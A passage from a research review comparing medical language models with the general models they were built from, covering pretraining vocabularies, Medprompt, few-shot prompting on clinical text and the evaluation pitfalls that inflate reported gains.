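BERT's general vocabulary splits "naloxone", a drug that reverses opioid overdose, into "na", "lo", "xon" and "e", so a model has to learn what these pieces mean together. Gu and colleagues argue that this uses up capacity and training. The splitting also makes the input longer. An average PubMedQA example takes 343 tokens with the general vocabulary and 293 with the biomedical one.

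It is less clear how much this helped. Continuing BERT's training on PubMed with its original vocabulary gave a BLURB average of 80.0. Using the PubMed vocabulary but training on general text first also gave 80.0. Combining the PubMed vocabulary with training from scratch on PubMed raised the average to 81.2, but well over half of that gain came from the 140 BioASQ questions.

The later medical models mostly could not use this advantage. Meditron and BioMistral kept the vocabularies of their general base models, apart from a few tokens that Meditron's developers added for things like citations.

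### Did hospitals still need clinical models?

By early 2023 GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, could attempt a clinical task from a prompt alone. Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*, asked whether a hospital still had any reason to use a specialised one. They tested 12 models on three tasks: MedNLI, questions about radiology reports (RadQA), and finding the sentences in discharge summaries that call for follow-up (CLIP). They fine-tuned most of the models on each task, but GPT-3 and one other large model got only a prompt. Five of the 12 show the pattern:

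| Model | Weights | Pretraining text | Adapted by | MedNLI accuracy | RadQA F1 | CLIP F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 345 million | General | Fine-tuning | 85.2 | 68.4 | 67.7 |
| BioClinRoBERTa | 345 million | PubMed and notes | Fine-tuning | 90.0 | 75.9 | 70.7 |
| PubMedGPT | 2.7 billion | PubMed | Fine-tuning | 87.0 | 69.8 | 66.6 |
| T5-XL | 3 billion | Almost all general | Fine-tuning | 86.9 | 72.9 | 64.0 |
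| GPT-3 | 175 billion | Undisclosed | Prompting | 80.5 | 61.9 | 14.6 |

Lehman and colleagues concluded that small clinical models were still worth having. On MedNLI, BioClinRoBERTa beat GPT-3 even when fine-tuned on only 1% of the training examples. On RadQA, GPT-3 beat the small clinical models only when they were trained on just 49 examples. Clinical models could also cost less to run, since one with 770 million weights roughly matched the general T5-XL, which is four times its size. Lehman and colleagues estimated that the savings would repay the cost of pretraining after about 40 billion tokens of use, or some two and a half years of one large hospital system's notes.

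The gap between BioClinRoBERTa and GPT-3 reflects both pretraining and task fine-tuning, though, because only BioClinRoBERTa was fine-tuned on the tasks. RoBERTa is a much better comparison because it has the same design, size and fine-tuning as BioClinRoBERTa. Against that baseline, pretraining on clinical and biomedical text added 3 to 7.5 points. This may slightly overstate the benefit, since the notes in all three tasks come from the MIMIC databases, as did the notes in BioClinRoBERTa's pretraining. GPT-3's very low CLIP score is partly due to oddities of that dataset, such as headings that count as follow-up instructions because of the sentence after them.

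Training on journal articles helped PubMedGPT more with exams than with clinical notes. It beat the clinical model GatorTron by 10 points on US licensing-exam questions but lost to it on MedNLI and RadQA, two tests based on clinical notes.

Other evidence from 2023 was mixed. *An extensive benchmark study on biomedical text generation and mining with ChatGPT* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT, when prompted, averaged 58.5 on BLURB, against 84.3 for the best existing model. But *A Survey of Spanish Clinical Language Models* (2023) reports that none of the Spanish clinical models it tested beat a large general multilingual model. Lehman and colleagues had not tested ChatGPT, and GPT-4 came out the month after their paper.

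### The same recipe for generative models

Developers turned to models that generate text largely because encoders need labelled examples for every new task. For PMC-LLaMA, the first prominent open-weight attempt, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2023) collected 4.8 million papers (75 billion tokens) and 30,000 medical textbooks (4 billion tokens). They considered textbooks more useful for basic knowledge, so each training batch had 15 parts textbook to 4 parts papers and 1 part general text. They then instruction-tuned the model on 202 million tokens of medical conversations, exam questions with explanations, and facts from a medical knowledge base.

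They also measured the effect of each stage on the 13-billion-weight model:

| Training added to LLaMA-13B | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task fine-tuning | 45.5 | 51.4 | 76.4 |
| Biomedical pretraining, then task fine-tuning | 48.2 | 54.2 | 77.1 |
| Biomedical pretraining, then instruction tuning | 56.4 | 56.0 | 77.9 |

Pretraining added up to 2.7 points. On MedQA, replacing plain task fine-tuning with the instruction data added another 8.

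The result that drew attention was PMC-LLaMA's average of 64.4% on the three sets, compared with 55.0% for ChatGPT, which was presumably far larger. But PMC-LLaMA's instruction data included the training questions of all three sets, and Wu and colleagues caution that the comparison is not completely fair. Ordinary LLaMA-13B, which had no biomedical pretraining, also beat ChatGPT after fine-tuning on the same training questions, averaging 57.8% in their table.

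### Meditron

Meditron was a much larger test of the idea, and its developers did compare it with its base model. *MEDITRON-70B* (Chen, Hernández Cano et al., 2023) describes a corpus of 48.1 billion tokens. Full-text papers make up about 87% of the training portion, and abstracts of other papers about 12%. The most distinctive part is 46,000 clinical guidelines from bodies such as the World Health Organization and Britain's NICE, but they make up only 0.2%.

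The last 1% is general text. A model that trains only on new material can lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Mixing in some of the old kind of text, known as replay, reduces the loss. In trials that ended with task fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B averaged 54.6% when pretrained further on papers alone and 56.2% on papers with replay. Adding the abstracts and guidelines raised the average to 58.9%, but all of that gain came from PubMedQA.

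The full training run for the 70-billion-parameter Meditron model used 128 GPUs and must have taken about two weeks at the reported speed. Chen, Hernández Cano and colleagues then tested Llama 2 and Meditron with the same kind of few-shot prompt, which had three worked examples for the small models and five for the large ones.

| Test | Llama-2-7B | Meditron-7B | Llama-2-70B | Meditron-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
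| MMLU, medical subjects | 41.4 | 42.3 | 71.3 | 71.5 |
| PubMedQA | 49.1 | 69.3 | 72.8 | 79.8 |
| MedMCQA | 37.9 | 36.3 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| MedQA, five options | 29.1 | 28.7 | 49.0 | 52.0 |
| MedQA, four options | 35.4 | 37.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| Average | 38.6 | 42.8 | 60.8 | 63.3 |

Without PubMedQA, the average gain shrinks from 4.2 points to 0.2 for the small model and from 2.5 to 1.4 for the large one. The PubMedQA gain is also hard to interpret. Llama-2-7B's score there varied so much with the worked examples it was given that the reported margin is ±51.1 points. Meditron may simply have answered yes, no or maybe more consistently. The 16 million PubMed abstracts it was trained on may well include some that PubMedQA uses, including the conclusions that the test leaves out.

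Meditron's best results came after task fine-tuning. Meditron and Llama 2, each with 70 billion parameters, scored 70.2% and 63.8% on four-option MedQA when they reasoned step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts. That gap is too large to be due to which 1,273 questions were in the test. Meditron's average lead across all the tests was smaller, at 2.8 points with voting and 1.8 without.

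### BioMistral and a second look at pretraining

In *BioMistral*, Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2024) worked on a smaller scale, training Mistral-7B-Instruct on 3 billion tokens from PubMed Central with a limit of 20 hours on a French supercomputer. In few-shot tests, BioMistral beat its base model on eight of ten question sets, mostly by one to five points. On PubMedQA, however, accuracy dropped from 72.2% to 37.6%, which pulled BioMistral's overall average down to 50.3%, below the base model's 51.2%. Bad formatting can't explain the drop, because the test allowed only the option letters as answers. Meditron, also trained on PubMed articles, had made a large gain on the same test.

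Labrak and colleagues recovered most of the loss by blending BioMistral's weights with those of the original Mistral. The best blend averaged 55.4%, better than either model alone. The paper's abstract claims superior performance over existing open-source medical models. Its table supports this, but the claim covers only other medical models, most of them built from the older Llama and Llama 2.

Later in 2024, Christophe and colleagues found a possible reason why pretraining had looked so weak by itself. They continued pretraining Mistral-7B on 260 billion tokens of mixed clinical and general text, and throughout that training it answered medical questions worse than before. After instruction tuning, however, it scored 58.4% on MedQA, compared with 54.3% for a Mistral-7B that had the same instruction tuning but no extra pretraining.

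### What the early claims left open

Isolating the effect of medical pretraining requires comparing a medical model with its base model after both have had the same fine-tuning. In that comparison, Meditron-70B led Llama-2-70B by only 1.8 points on average, though it led Clinical Camel, another medical model, by 11.6. Jeong and colleagues checked the original reports on seven families of medical language models and found that three included no comparison with the base model.

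None of the seven reports tested whether the gains were statistically significant, and none fully accounted for the effect of the prompt. The Meditron and BioMistral developers varied the worked examples but kept the wording fixed. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study by Jeong and colleagues, warns that using a single fixed prompt without significance tests can make the benefits look too large. A controlled comparison therefore had to test whether a medical model still outperforms a general model when each has its best prompt, and whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

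The expected benefit also depended on how much the base model still had to learn. The original BERT was trained only on Wikipedia and books. Jeong and colleagues point out that newer general models may already have been trained on the PubMed articles used for biomedical pretraining. Their training text is much less likely to include hospital notes, but nobody had yet tested these generative medical models on questions about real notes.

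## How far does prompting alone take a general model?

Before Meditron and BioMistral appeared, Google had tuned two much larger closed models for medicine. In November 2023, Microsoft researchers got GPT-4 to outscore the better of the two on exam questions by changing only the prompt, without giving it any medical training.

### Med-PaLM 2 against GPT-4

Google started with Flan-PaLM, a general instruction-tuned model with 540 billion weights. According to *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), Flan-PaLM beat the previous best MedQA result by over 17 points using only a combination of prompting methods. Its answers to ordinary people's health questions still had serious gaps, so Google made Med-PaLM to close them. Five clinicians prepared the training examples, and training adjusted only a short string of numbers that goes in front of every prompt. This training did not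 improve exam scores. Med-PaLM got 67.2% on MedQA, compared with 67.6% for Flan-PaLM.

Google built Med-PaLM 2 by training all the weights of PaLM 2, a newer general model, on medical instructions and parts of the exam sets. It scored 86.5%. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Nori, Lee and colleagues compared Med-PaLM 2 with GPT-4, using both a simple prompt and a more elaborate method they called Medprompt for GPT-4.

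| Test | GPT-4, five examples | Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4 with Medprompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 81.4 | 86.5 | 90.2 |
| MedMCQA | 72.4 | 72.3 | 79.1 |
| PubMedQA | 75.2 | 81.8 | 82.0 |

With the simple prompt, GPT-4 scored lower than Med-PaLM 2 on two of these tests and matched it on the third. With Medprompt, it scored higher on all three, though its lead on PubMedQA was only one question in 500. Med-PaLM 2 also used elaborate prompting, with up to 44 model calls per question, compared with five for Medprompt.

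### Medprompt step by step

In Medprompt's preparation stage, GPT-4 answers the training questions from the exam set, writing out its reasoning before each answer (chain-of-thought prompting). The program discards the questions GPT-4 gets wrong and stores the rest with its reasoning, on the assumption that a right answer usually means sound reasoning.

The program also turns every stored question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a test question arrives, the program computes its embedding too and looks for the five stored questions closest to it. For two embeddings u and v, the measure of closeness is the cosine similarity:

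> similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

For a question about metformin and failing kidneys, the five retrieved questions would probably be about diabetes drugs or kidney disease. The prompt lists them with their reasoning and answers, followed by the new question. GPT-4 then writes its own reasoning and picks an option.

The program then repeats this until it has five answers. It shuffles the options each time because GPT-4 is somewhat more likely to choose options in certain positions. "Stop it" might be option C in the first run and option A in the second. The final answer is the option chosen most often, regardless of its letter.

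Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models* gives GPT-4's MedQA score after each addition:

| Prompt | MedQA | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 81.7 | |
| Five random examples | 83.9 | 2.2 |
| Random examples with GPT-4's reasoning | 87.3 | 3.4 |
| Similar examples with GPT-4's reasoning | 88.4 | 1.1 |
| The same, with shuffled options and a vote | 90.2 | 1.8 |

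Having the model write out its reasoning helped most, although the gains would differ if the prompting steps were added in another order. The gains are also small enough for details of the set-up to matter. For example, GPT-4 with five examples scored 83.9% here but 81.4% in the previous table.

With a fixed set of five examples and no voting, GPT-4 scored 86.9% when the examples included reasoning it had written itself and 83.8% when they included reasoning from the clinical experts who had written Med-PaLM 2's prompts. The score with expert reasoning was no better than GPT-4's score with random examples and no reasoning. Nori and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's explanations, which were longer and went in smaller steps, may suit the model better.

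Despite its name, nothing in Medprompt is specific to medicine. Compared with a zero-shot prompt, it raised GPT-4's scores by 7.1 points on medical exams and by 7.3 points on exams in other fields, such as law, accounting and electrical engineering, along with two nursing sets. It also doesn't seem to have been fitted to the test questions. Nori and colleagues set aside a fifth of each dataset until the method was final, and GPT-4 did slightly better on that fifth (91.3% on average) than on the rest (90.6%).

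GPT-4's results with Medprompt show that a general model can get top exam scores without medical tuning. They don't show that medical tuning is useless, because GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are different models and nobody ran Medprompt on Med-PaLM 2. Medprompt also depends on labelled questions of the same kind as the test questions. MedQA has about ten thousand of these, but a hospital with a new kind of question about its own records may have none.

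### Do reasoning models still need examples?

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. This training built the most valuable part of Medprompt into the model. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA without any examples in the prompt. That score seems to include voting, since Microsoft reports 94.9% with a minimal prompt and a gain of 1.1 points from a vote over 15 runs. Both scores are well above that of GPT-4 with Medprompt.

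Adding examples to the prompt no longer helped reliably. The table shows the score with a minimal prompt, then the change in points from each addition. The Japanese test is the February 2024 national licensing exam, held after o1-preview's training data ended.

| Prompt | MedQA | MedMCQA | Japanese exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 94.9 | 81.4 | 95.6 |
| Five random examples | −1.4 | 0.0 | +1.2 |
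| Five similar examples | −2.2 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Detailed instructions | +0.2 | +0.9 | +1.6 |
| Vote over 15 runs | +1.1 | +2.0 | +1.5 |

Voting was the only part of Medprompt that still helped in every case, and it is expensive. Nori and colleagues estimate that answering all 1,273 MedQA questions cost about $5 using GPT-4o with simple examples (88% accuracy), $50 using GPT-4o with Medprompt (92%) and $500 using o1-preview with voting (96%). They also think o1-preview may have reached the ceiling of MedQA, since some questions have wrong labels or missing information. With so little room for improvement, the test can't show much about how examples in the prompt might affect performance on harder tasks.

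### What examples do for a weaker model

Open-weight models of the same period were in a very different position. Labrak, Rouvier and Dufour (2023), in *A Zero-shot and Few-shot Study of Instruction-Finetuned Large Language Models*, tested four general models on 13 biomedical and clinical tasks, with no examples and then with the five most similar training examples. These are the results for three of the models on four of the tasks:

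| Task | Flan-UL2 | ChatGPT | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| LitCovid: label articles by topic | 51.5 → 47.0 | 67.2 → 72.8 | 1.6 → 64.1 |
| BioASQ: yes-or-no questions | 91.0 → 91.6 | 89.2 → 92.0 | 79.1 → 79.8 |
| MedMCQA: exam questions | 41.1 → 43.3 | 48.9 → 56.4 | 24.9 → 29.5 |
| MedNLI: statements about notes | 77.0 → 79.2 | Not tested | 33.5 → 34.5 |

With examples in the prompt, Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model with fairly light instruction tuning, improved on all 13 tasks. Flan-UL2, an open-weight model tuned on a large collection of language tasks, improved on seven and got worse on six. The difference makes sense because a model that follows instructions badly can still continue a pattern set by examples. When labelling articles about cancer, Alpaca gave every article the same label until the prompt included examples. A model that already follows instructions well has less to gain,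 and the examples may make its answers worse.

However, they did not give Alpaca much medical ability. Its MedNLI score stayed close to the 33% expected from guessing among three answers, and its MedMCQA score rose only a little above the 25% expected from guessing among four. The huge gain on LitCovid came from learning how to do the labelling. *Evaluation of large language model performance* (Feng, Ronzano and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar case. Zephyr-7B, a small general model, went from 18.4% to 59.4% on PubMedQA when given longer instructions and three random examples. But a program that always answers yes scores about 55%, and most of the gain only brought the model up to that level.

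A small model can also pick up the wrong pattern from examples in its prompt. *Small Model Syndrome*, an anonymous conference submission, tested the parts of Medprompt on Llama-3.1-8B. Five random examples lowered its MedQA accuracy from 47.4% to 41.7%. Asking it to reason step by step without examples raised accuracy to 64.0%, but adding examples lowered that to about 61%. This is one model on one test, but Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, also found that examples hurt the accuracy of MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google. Three examples cut its MedMCQA accuracy from 47.6% to 35.7% and made it favour certain option letters much more strongly. Both models could already answer multiple-choice questions in the required form, so they had little to learn about the task from the examples.

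### Mixtral in the BioASQ challenge

BioASQ is a yearly competition in which systems search PubMed for relevant passages and use them to answer biomedical questions. Ateia and Kruschwitz (2024), in *Can Open-Source LLMs Compete with Commercial Models?*, entered the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B alongside closed models. In the part of the competition where they used mostly zero-shot prompts, Mixtral followed the instructions for writing search queries and extracting passages so inconsistently that they had no Mixtral results to submit.

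In another part, they put ten examples in the prompt. They also fine-tuned a copy of Mixtral on each sub-task with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves more memory by compressing the frozen weights. The table covers the stage where the organisers supplied the correct passages. Each cell gives the scores for two batches of questions.

| Model, with ten examples | Yes-or-no accuracy | Short answers | Lists, F1 |
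|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (closed) | 96, 96 | 25, 68 | 47, 50 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (closed) | 96, 92 | 25, 42 | 58, 50 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 92, 85 | 19, 63 | 40, 57 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, fine-tuned | 92, 92 | 24, 68 | 50, 57 |

The score for short answers gives partial credit when the model's first guess is wrong but a later one is right. With examples in the prompt, Mixtral was competitive. On list questions, it ranked 22nd of 39 systems in the first batch and first of 43 in the second.

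Ateia and Kruschwitz conclude that fine-tuning brought no measurable gain, and they recommend collecting examples instead. However, their experiment was too small to detect a moderate benefit. Each batch had only about 25 yes-or-no questions and 20 short-answer ones, so the difference between 85% and 92% is two questions. The fine-tuned Mixtral scored higher than the plain one in four of the six comparisons here, tied in one and scored a tenth of a point lower in the other, though it did worse at extracting passages. Both versions also had the ten examples in their prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning could have replaced them.

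### Newer models on clinical text

From the o1-preview results one might expect examples to matter less as models improve. On real clinical text that has not happened so far. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *BRIDGE*, tested 95 models on 87 tasks built from patient records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. Five randomly chosen examples improved the average score of 91 models, including very capable ones:

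| Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8 | 53.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 51.4 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 52.6 |
| MedGemma-27B | 40.8 | 52.0 |
| Meditron-70B | 15.7 | 32.1 |

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model like o1-preview, so the different result probably has more to do with the tasks than with the type of model. A licensing-exam question contains everything needed to understand it. Many of the tasks in *BRIDGE* require a model to extract symptoms or events according to rules that annotators agreed on, such as whether to extract "severe chest pain" or just "chest pain". A model can't work out these rules by reasoning, but it may infer them from five examples, and extraction tasks were among those that gained substantially from them. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, by contrast, helped only 11 of the 95 models.

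Meditron-70B's score doubled when the prompt included examples. Wu and colleagues suggest that medical models like it have seen too narrow a range of instructions, and that examples make up for this. Some of the gain also comes from better-formatted answers, since the researchers gave unreadable ones a random label or treated them as empty.

Smaller studies of newer models had mostly similar results. *Evaluation of large language models for VI-RADS reports* had chat models read MRI reports and assign a standard score for how likely a bladder tumour is to have grown into the muscle. Adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 61% to 94% and Gemini 2.0's from 29% to 83%, but Microsoft's Copilot, which also runs on a GPT-5 model, fell from 71% to 53%. In *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, which used real emergency-department conversations,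 all seven models did better with examples, but the best reached only 73.5%.

Examples can improve a model's judgment as well as the format of its answers. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) asked models to estimate from a patient's history how likely a disease was. It scored them by ROC-AUC, the probability that a patient who has the disease gets a higher estimate than one who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Five worked examples by GPT-5.4 raised the average from 0.552 to 0.648, while asking the models to reason step by step gave only 0.563. With the examples, the small model Qwen3-8B considered more of the relevant evidence, mentioning neurological signs or delirium in 80% of cases, up from 13%. An average of 0.648 is still weak, and some of the improvement may come from GPT-5.4's judgment, which the examples pass on.

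### Fitting patient notes into the prompt

Examples thus seem most useful on clinical records, where they also take up the most space because each one has to include its own note. With one 1,500-token note per patient, a prompt with five examples needs about 9,000 tokens, including the note being asked about, plus the instructions. Flan-UL2's context window holds 2,048 tokens, enough for the patient's own note but not for an example. Mixtral's holds about 32,000, but with three such notes per patient, the five-example prompt grows to 27,000 tokens plus the instructions. Even research abstracts can be too long for some models. Feng and colleagues had to drop the few-shot PubMedQA tests for two of their five models.

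Larger windows remove this limit, but the model must still process all the extra text for every question, which adds time and expense. When Ateia and Kruschwitz had models extract passages from up to 50 articles per question, they gave Claude 3 Opus one example instead of ten because the model was too slow. At list prices, ten examples would have cost at least 30 times as much with Opus as with Mixtral. Examples from real records also put other patients' information into the prompt. Ateia and Kruschwitz advise removing personal details first because a model may repeat them in its answer.

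## Does a medical model beat the general model it was built from?

Open-weight medical models released in 2023 and 2024 generally do not beat the general models they were built from. The most careful evidence comes from Jeong and colleagues, who tested ten of these medical models, each against its own base model.

### Each model gets its own best prompt

Jeong and colleagues used 13 sets of medical knowledge questions (two versions of MedQA, plus MedMCQA, PubMedQA and nine MMLU subjects) and eight sets based on clinical notes. They report a total of 22 sets but list 21.

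A model's accuracy can depend on prompt details that carry no meaning, such as whether the word "Question" is in capitals, what punctuation follows it and how the options are separated. The details that suit a medical model may not suit its base model, so the researchers chose prompts separately for each model. A program generated ten formats by combining such details at random, and the researchers wrote one more by hand. The program also drew ten different sets of three worked examples from the training questions, which made 11 × 10 = 110 possible few-shot prompts. The researchers tried these on up to 500 validation questions and used the most accurate prompt for the real test. For zero-shot prompts, they searched only the 11 formats. Where a medical model's developers had published a complete format for such questions, as BioMistral's had, the researchers kept it and varied only the examples.

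The prompt search needs labelled questions, so the zero-shot results are not strictly zero-shot, as Jeong and colleagues acknowledge. The search is also unreliable on the MMLU subjects, which have between 11 and 33 validation questions each. For medical genetics, it chooses among 110 prompts using only 11 questions, so the choice depends a lot on luck. This adds noise to both models' scores, but there is no obvious reason it would favour either one.

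### Mostly ties and losses

The table shows the medical models' win, tie and loss rates as percentages. The last column shows the results with constrained decoding.

| Questions | Examples in prompt | Written answers: win / tie / loss | Letters only: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | None | 9.0 / 56.2 / 34.8 | 16.9 / 68.5 / 14.6 |
| Medical knowledge | Three | 12.4 / 49.4 / 38.2 | 11.2 / 74.2 / 14.6 |
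| Clinical notes | None | 28.0 / 36.0 / 36.0 | 34.7 / 37.3 / 28.0 |
| Clinical notes | Three | 26.7 / 16.7 / 56.7 | 33.3 / 23.3 / 43.3 |

With written answers, the medical models lost more often than they won in every row. The last row, which looks the worst, is based on only 30 comparisons, while the others are based on 75 or 89. It has fewer because only three of the note-based sets have texts short enough to leave room for examples.

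Results differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. Each cell below gives a medical model's wins and then its losses against its base model, using written answers. The remaining comparisons were ties. The researchers left the Med42 models out of the knowledge tests because those models had been trained on the same question sets.

| Medical model | Base model | Knowledge, no examples (13 sets) | Knowledge, three examples (13 sets) | Notes, no examples (8 sets) | Notes, three examples (3 sets) |
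|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med42-v2-70B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | – | – | 1–2 | 0–2 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1–3 | 4–0 | 0–2 | 0–3 |
| Med42-v1-70B | Llama-2-70B | – | – | 6–0 | 2–0 |
| Meditron-70B | Llama-2-70B | 0–5 | 0–4 | 0–6 | 1–1 |
| Clinical Camel-70B | Llama-2-70B | 3–1 (11 sets) | 0–4 (11 sets) | 7–0 | 0–2 |
| Med42-v2-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | – | – | 3–1 | 2–1 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama-3-8B | 0–7 | 1–4 | 2–3 | 1–2 |
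| Meditron-7B | Llama-2-7B | 0–4 | 0–10 | 1–1 (3 sets) | 1–2 |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 4–0 | 6–0 | 1–4 | 1–2 |
| BioMedGPT-LM-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0–11 | 0–12 | 0–8 | 0–2 |

BioMedGPT-LM alone accounts for more than a third of the losses on knowledge questions, but its results reflect poor documentation more than medical knowledge. Its developers published no prompt format for questions of this kind, and on the notes it often refused to answer or gave irrelevant answers. When it could answer only with a letter, its zero-shot record on knowledge questions changed from 11 losses to one win and one loss.

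BioMistral-7B is the clearest exception on knowledge questions, where it never lost to its base model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. But that base model is weak, and BioMistral's own scores were still fairly low. Part of its advantage came from giving readable answers. With three examples in the prompt, its wins fell from six to one when both models could answer only with a letter. On clinical notes it lost more often than it won, which is not surprising because its medical training consisted of journal articles.

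Med42-v1-70B and Clinical Camel did best on notes. On four sets that ask whether a patient's record shows asthma, coronary artery disease, diabetes or obesity, they gained around 20 points or more over Llama-2-70B. Their apparent gains may partly reflect Llama-2-70B's lack of instruction tuning, which seems to explain most of Clinical Camel's gain. Without examples in the prompts, Clinical Camel won on seven of the eight note-based sets, including at least two of the three with short texts. When the prompts included examples, which show the base model what to do, it won on none of those three and lost on two.

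Med42-v1-70B kept its lead when the prompt contained examples, so its medical training probably helped. That training was mainly instruction tuning rather than biomedical pretraining.

### How a 9% win rate becomes 74%

These results differ greatly from what the models' developers had reported. To find out why, Jeong and colleagues repeated their analysis less carefully. They gave each medical model and its base model the prompt that worked best for the medical model. They also dropped the significance test and counted whichever model had the higher raw score as the winner. With the same models and questions, the medical models' zero-shot win rate rose from 9.0% to 74.2% on knowledge questions and from 28.0% to 60.0% on notes.

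Removing the significance test turns nearly all ties into wins or losses. If the ties on knowledge questions had split evenly, that step alone would have raised the win rate to about 37%. Much of the remaining rise presumably comes from the shared prompt, which can have a large effect even when the significance test is kept. With three examples and prompts chosen separately for each model, Clinical Camel had no wins and four losses against Llama-2-70B on the 11 knowledge sets it had not trained on. When Llama-2-70B had to use Clinical Camel's prompts, Clinical Camel had six wins and no losses.

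The prompts hardly differed. For the MMLU questions on clinical knowledge, Clinical Camel did best when the word "Question" had double asterisks on each side and an equals sign after it. Llama-2-70B did best with three hash signs before the word and a colon after it. Both prompts used the same instruction, although the worked examples could differ.

None of this has to be intentional. Someone who has spent months on a medical model will have found prompts that suit it, and may then run the base model with the same ones. Outsiders often cannot check the comparison, because only two of the seven model families in the study came with a complete prompt format for multiple-choice questions. Jeong and colleagues could not reliably reproduce Meditron's few-shot results with the format in its published code, so they searched for a better one.

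In contrast, *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) reports that medical models beat general models of the same size on every reasoning dataset in its zero-shot tests. However, the general models were all versions of Llama 2, while two of the three medical models it names, MedAlpaca-7B and PMC-LLaMA-13B, were built from first-generation Llama models. The third, Clinical Camel, lost most of its lead over Llama-2-70B when the prompt included examples. The result may still be right for zero-shot use, but it doesn't isolate the effect of medical training.

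### After fine-tuning both models on the task

A medical model might be a better starting point for further training even if it answers no better without it. Developers had used the BERT-family models this way. To test this possibility, Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both models in each pair on the training questions of every dataset except MMLU, which has only five per subject. They used low-rank adapters and tried 15 combinations of adapter size and learning rate for each model and dataset.

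| Questions | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

On knowledge questions, the medical models were now better. They won 14 of 26 comparisons and lost none, although the average gain was only 1.6 points. Meditron's developers had found a similar lead of 1.8 points over Llama-2-70B after fine-tuning both models. Even BioMedGPT-LM, which had done badly with prompts, won on three of the four knowledge sets. Biomedical training did teach these models something useful for exams, but the benefit was small and only showed reliably once both the medical and general models had learned the form of the task.

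On clinical notes, 68 of the 75 comparisons were ties. Some ties are expected because five of the eight test sets have fewer than 360 questions. But MedNLI has 1,422 and the two abbreviation sets have more than 3,000 each, so a consistent benefit of even a few points should have shown up there. Fine-tuning also brought all the models, whatever their size, to a high level on these tasks, which left less room for a difference.

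The result applies only to fine-tuning with adapters. Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, can work better by an amount that varies between tasks, but Jeong and colleagues did not have the computing power to try it. It might widen the gap between the models or remove it.

### Unfamiliar cases from medical journals

MedQA and MedMCQA have been online for years, and developers trained several medical models directly on them. For *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024) chose questions that were unlikely to be in the models' training data. They used 140 recently published case challenges from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) and 347 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Each describes a patient and offers several possible answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent for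 six of the medical models they tested.

| Medical model | JAMA | NEJM | General model | JAMA | NEJM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 66.4 | 74.1 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 65.0 | 74.6 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 17.9 | 30.0 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 57.1 | 64.3 |
| Med42-v1-70B | 52.9 | 56.5 | Llama-2-70B-Chat | 45.7 | 43.5 |
| Clinical Camel-70B | 49.3 | 38.9 | Llama-2-70B-Chat | 45.7 | 43.5 |
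| BioMistral-7B | 27.9 | 37.2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 52.1 | 46.4 |
| Meditron-7B | 12.9 | 4.9 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44.3 | 26.8 |

OpenBioLLM-70B got two more JAMA cases right than Llama-3-70B-Instruct and two fewer NEJM cases, so the models were effectively equal. OpenBioLLM-8B did far worse than the small Llama 3. The exact choice of base model matters little for this result, because OpenBioLLM-8B also lost most of its statistically significant comparisons with the plain version of Llama-3-8B in the study by Jeong and colleagues.

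For other rows, the choice of general model matters a great deal. Meditron-7B was built from plain Llama-2-7B, not the chat version, and had no instruction tuning. It produced nothing comprehensible until Dorfner and colleagues rearranged the prompt, and its score of 4.9% on multiple-choice questions is too far below guessing to measure medical knowledge. BioMistral was built from version 0.1 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, but the table compares it with version 0.2, which is better.

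The same kind of mismatch makes the result for Med42-v1-70B more convincing. This model was also built from plain Llama-2-70B, so instruction tuning alone could explain its lead in the other study. This study compared it with Meta's instruction-tuned version, and it still scored 13 points higher on the NEJM cases, with 95% intervals that do not overlap (51–61% and 38–49%). Clinical Camel did not have a similar lead.

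### Twelve models on clinical documents

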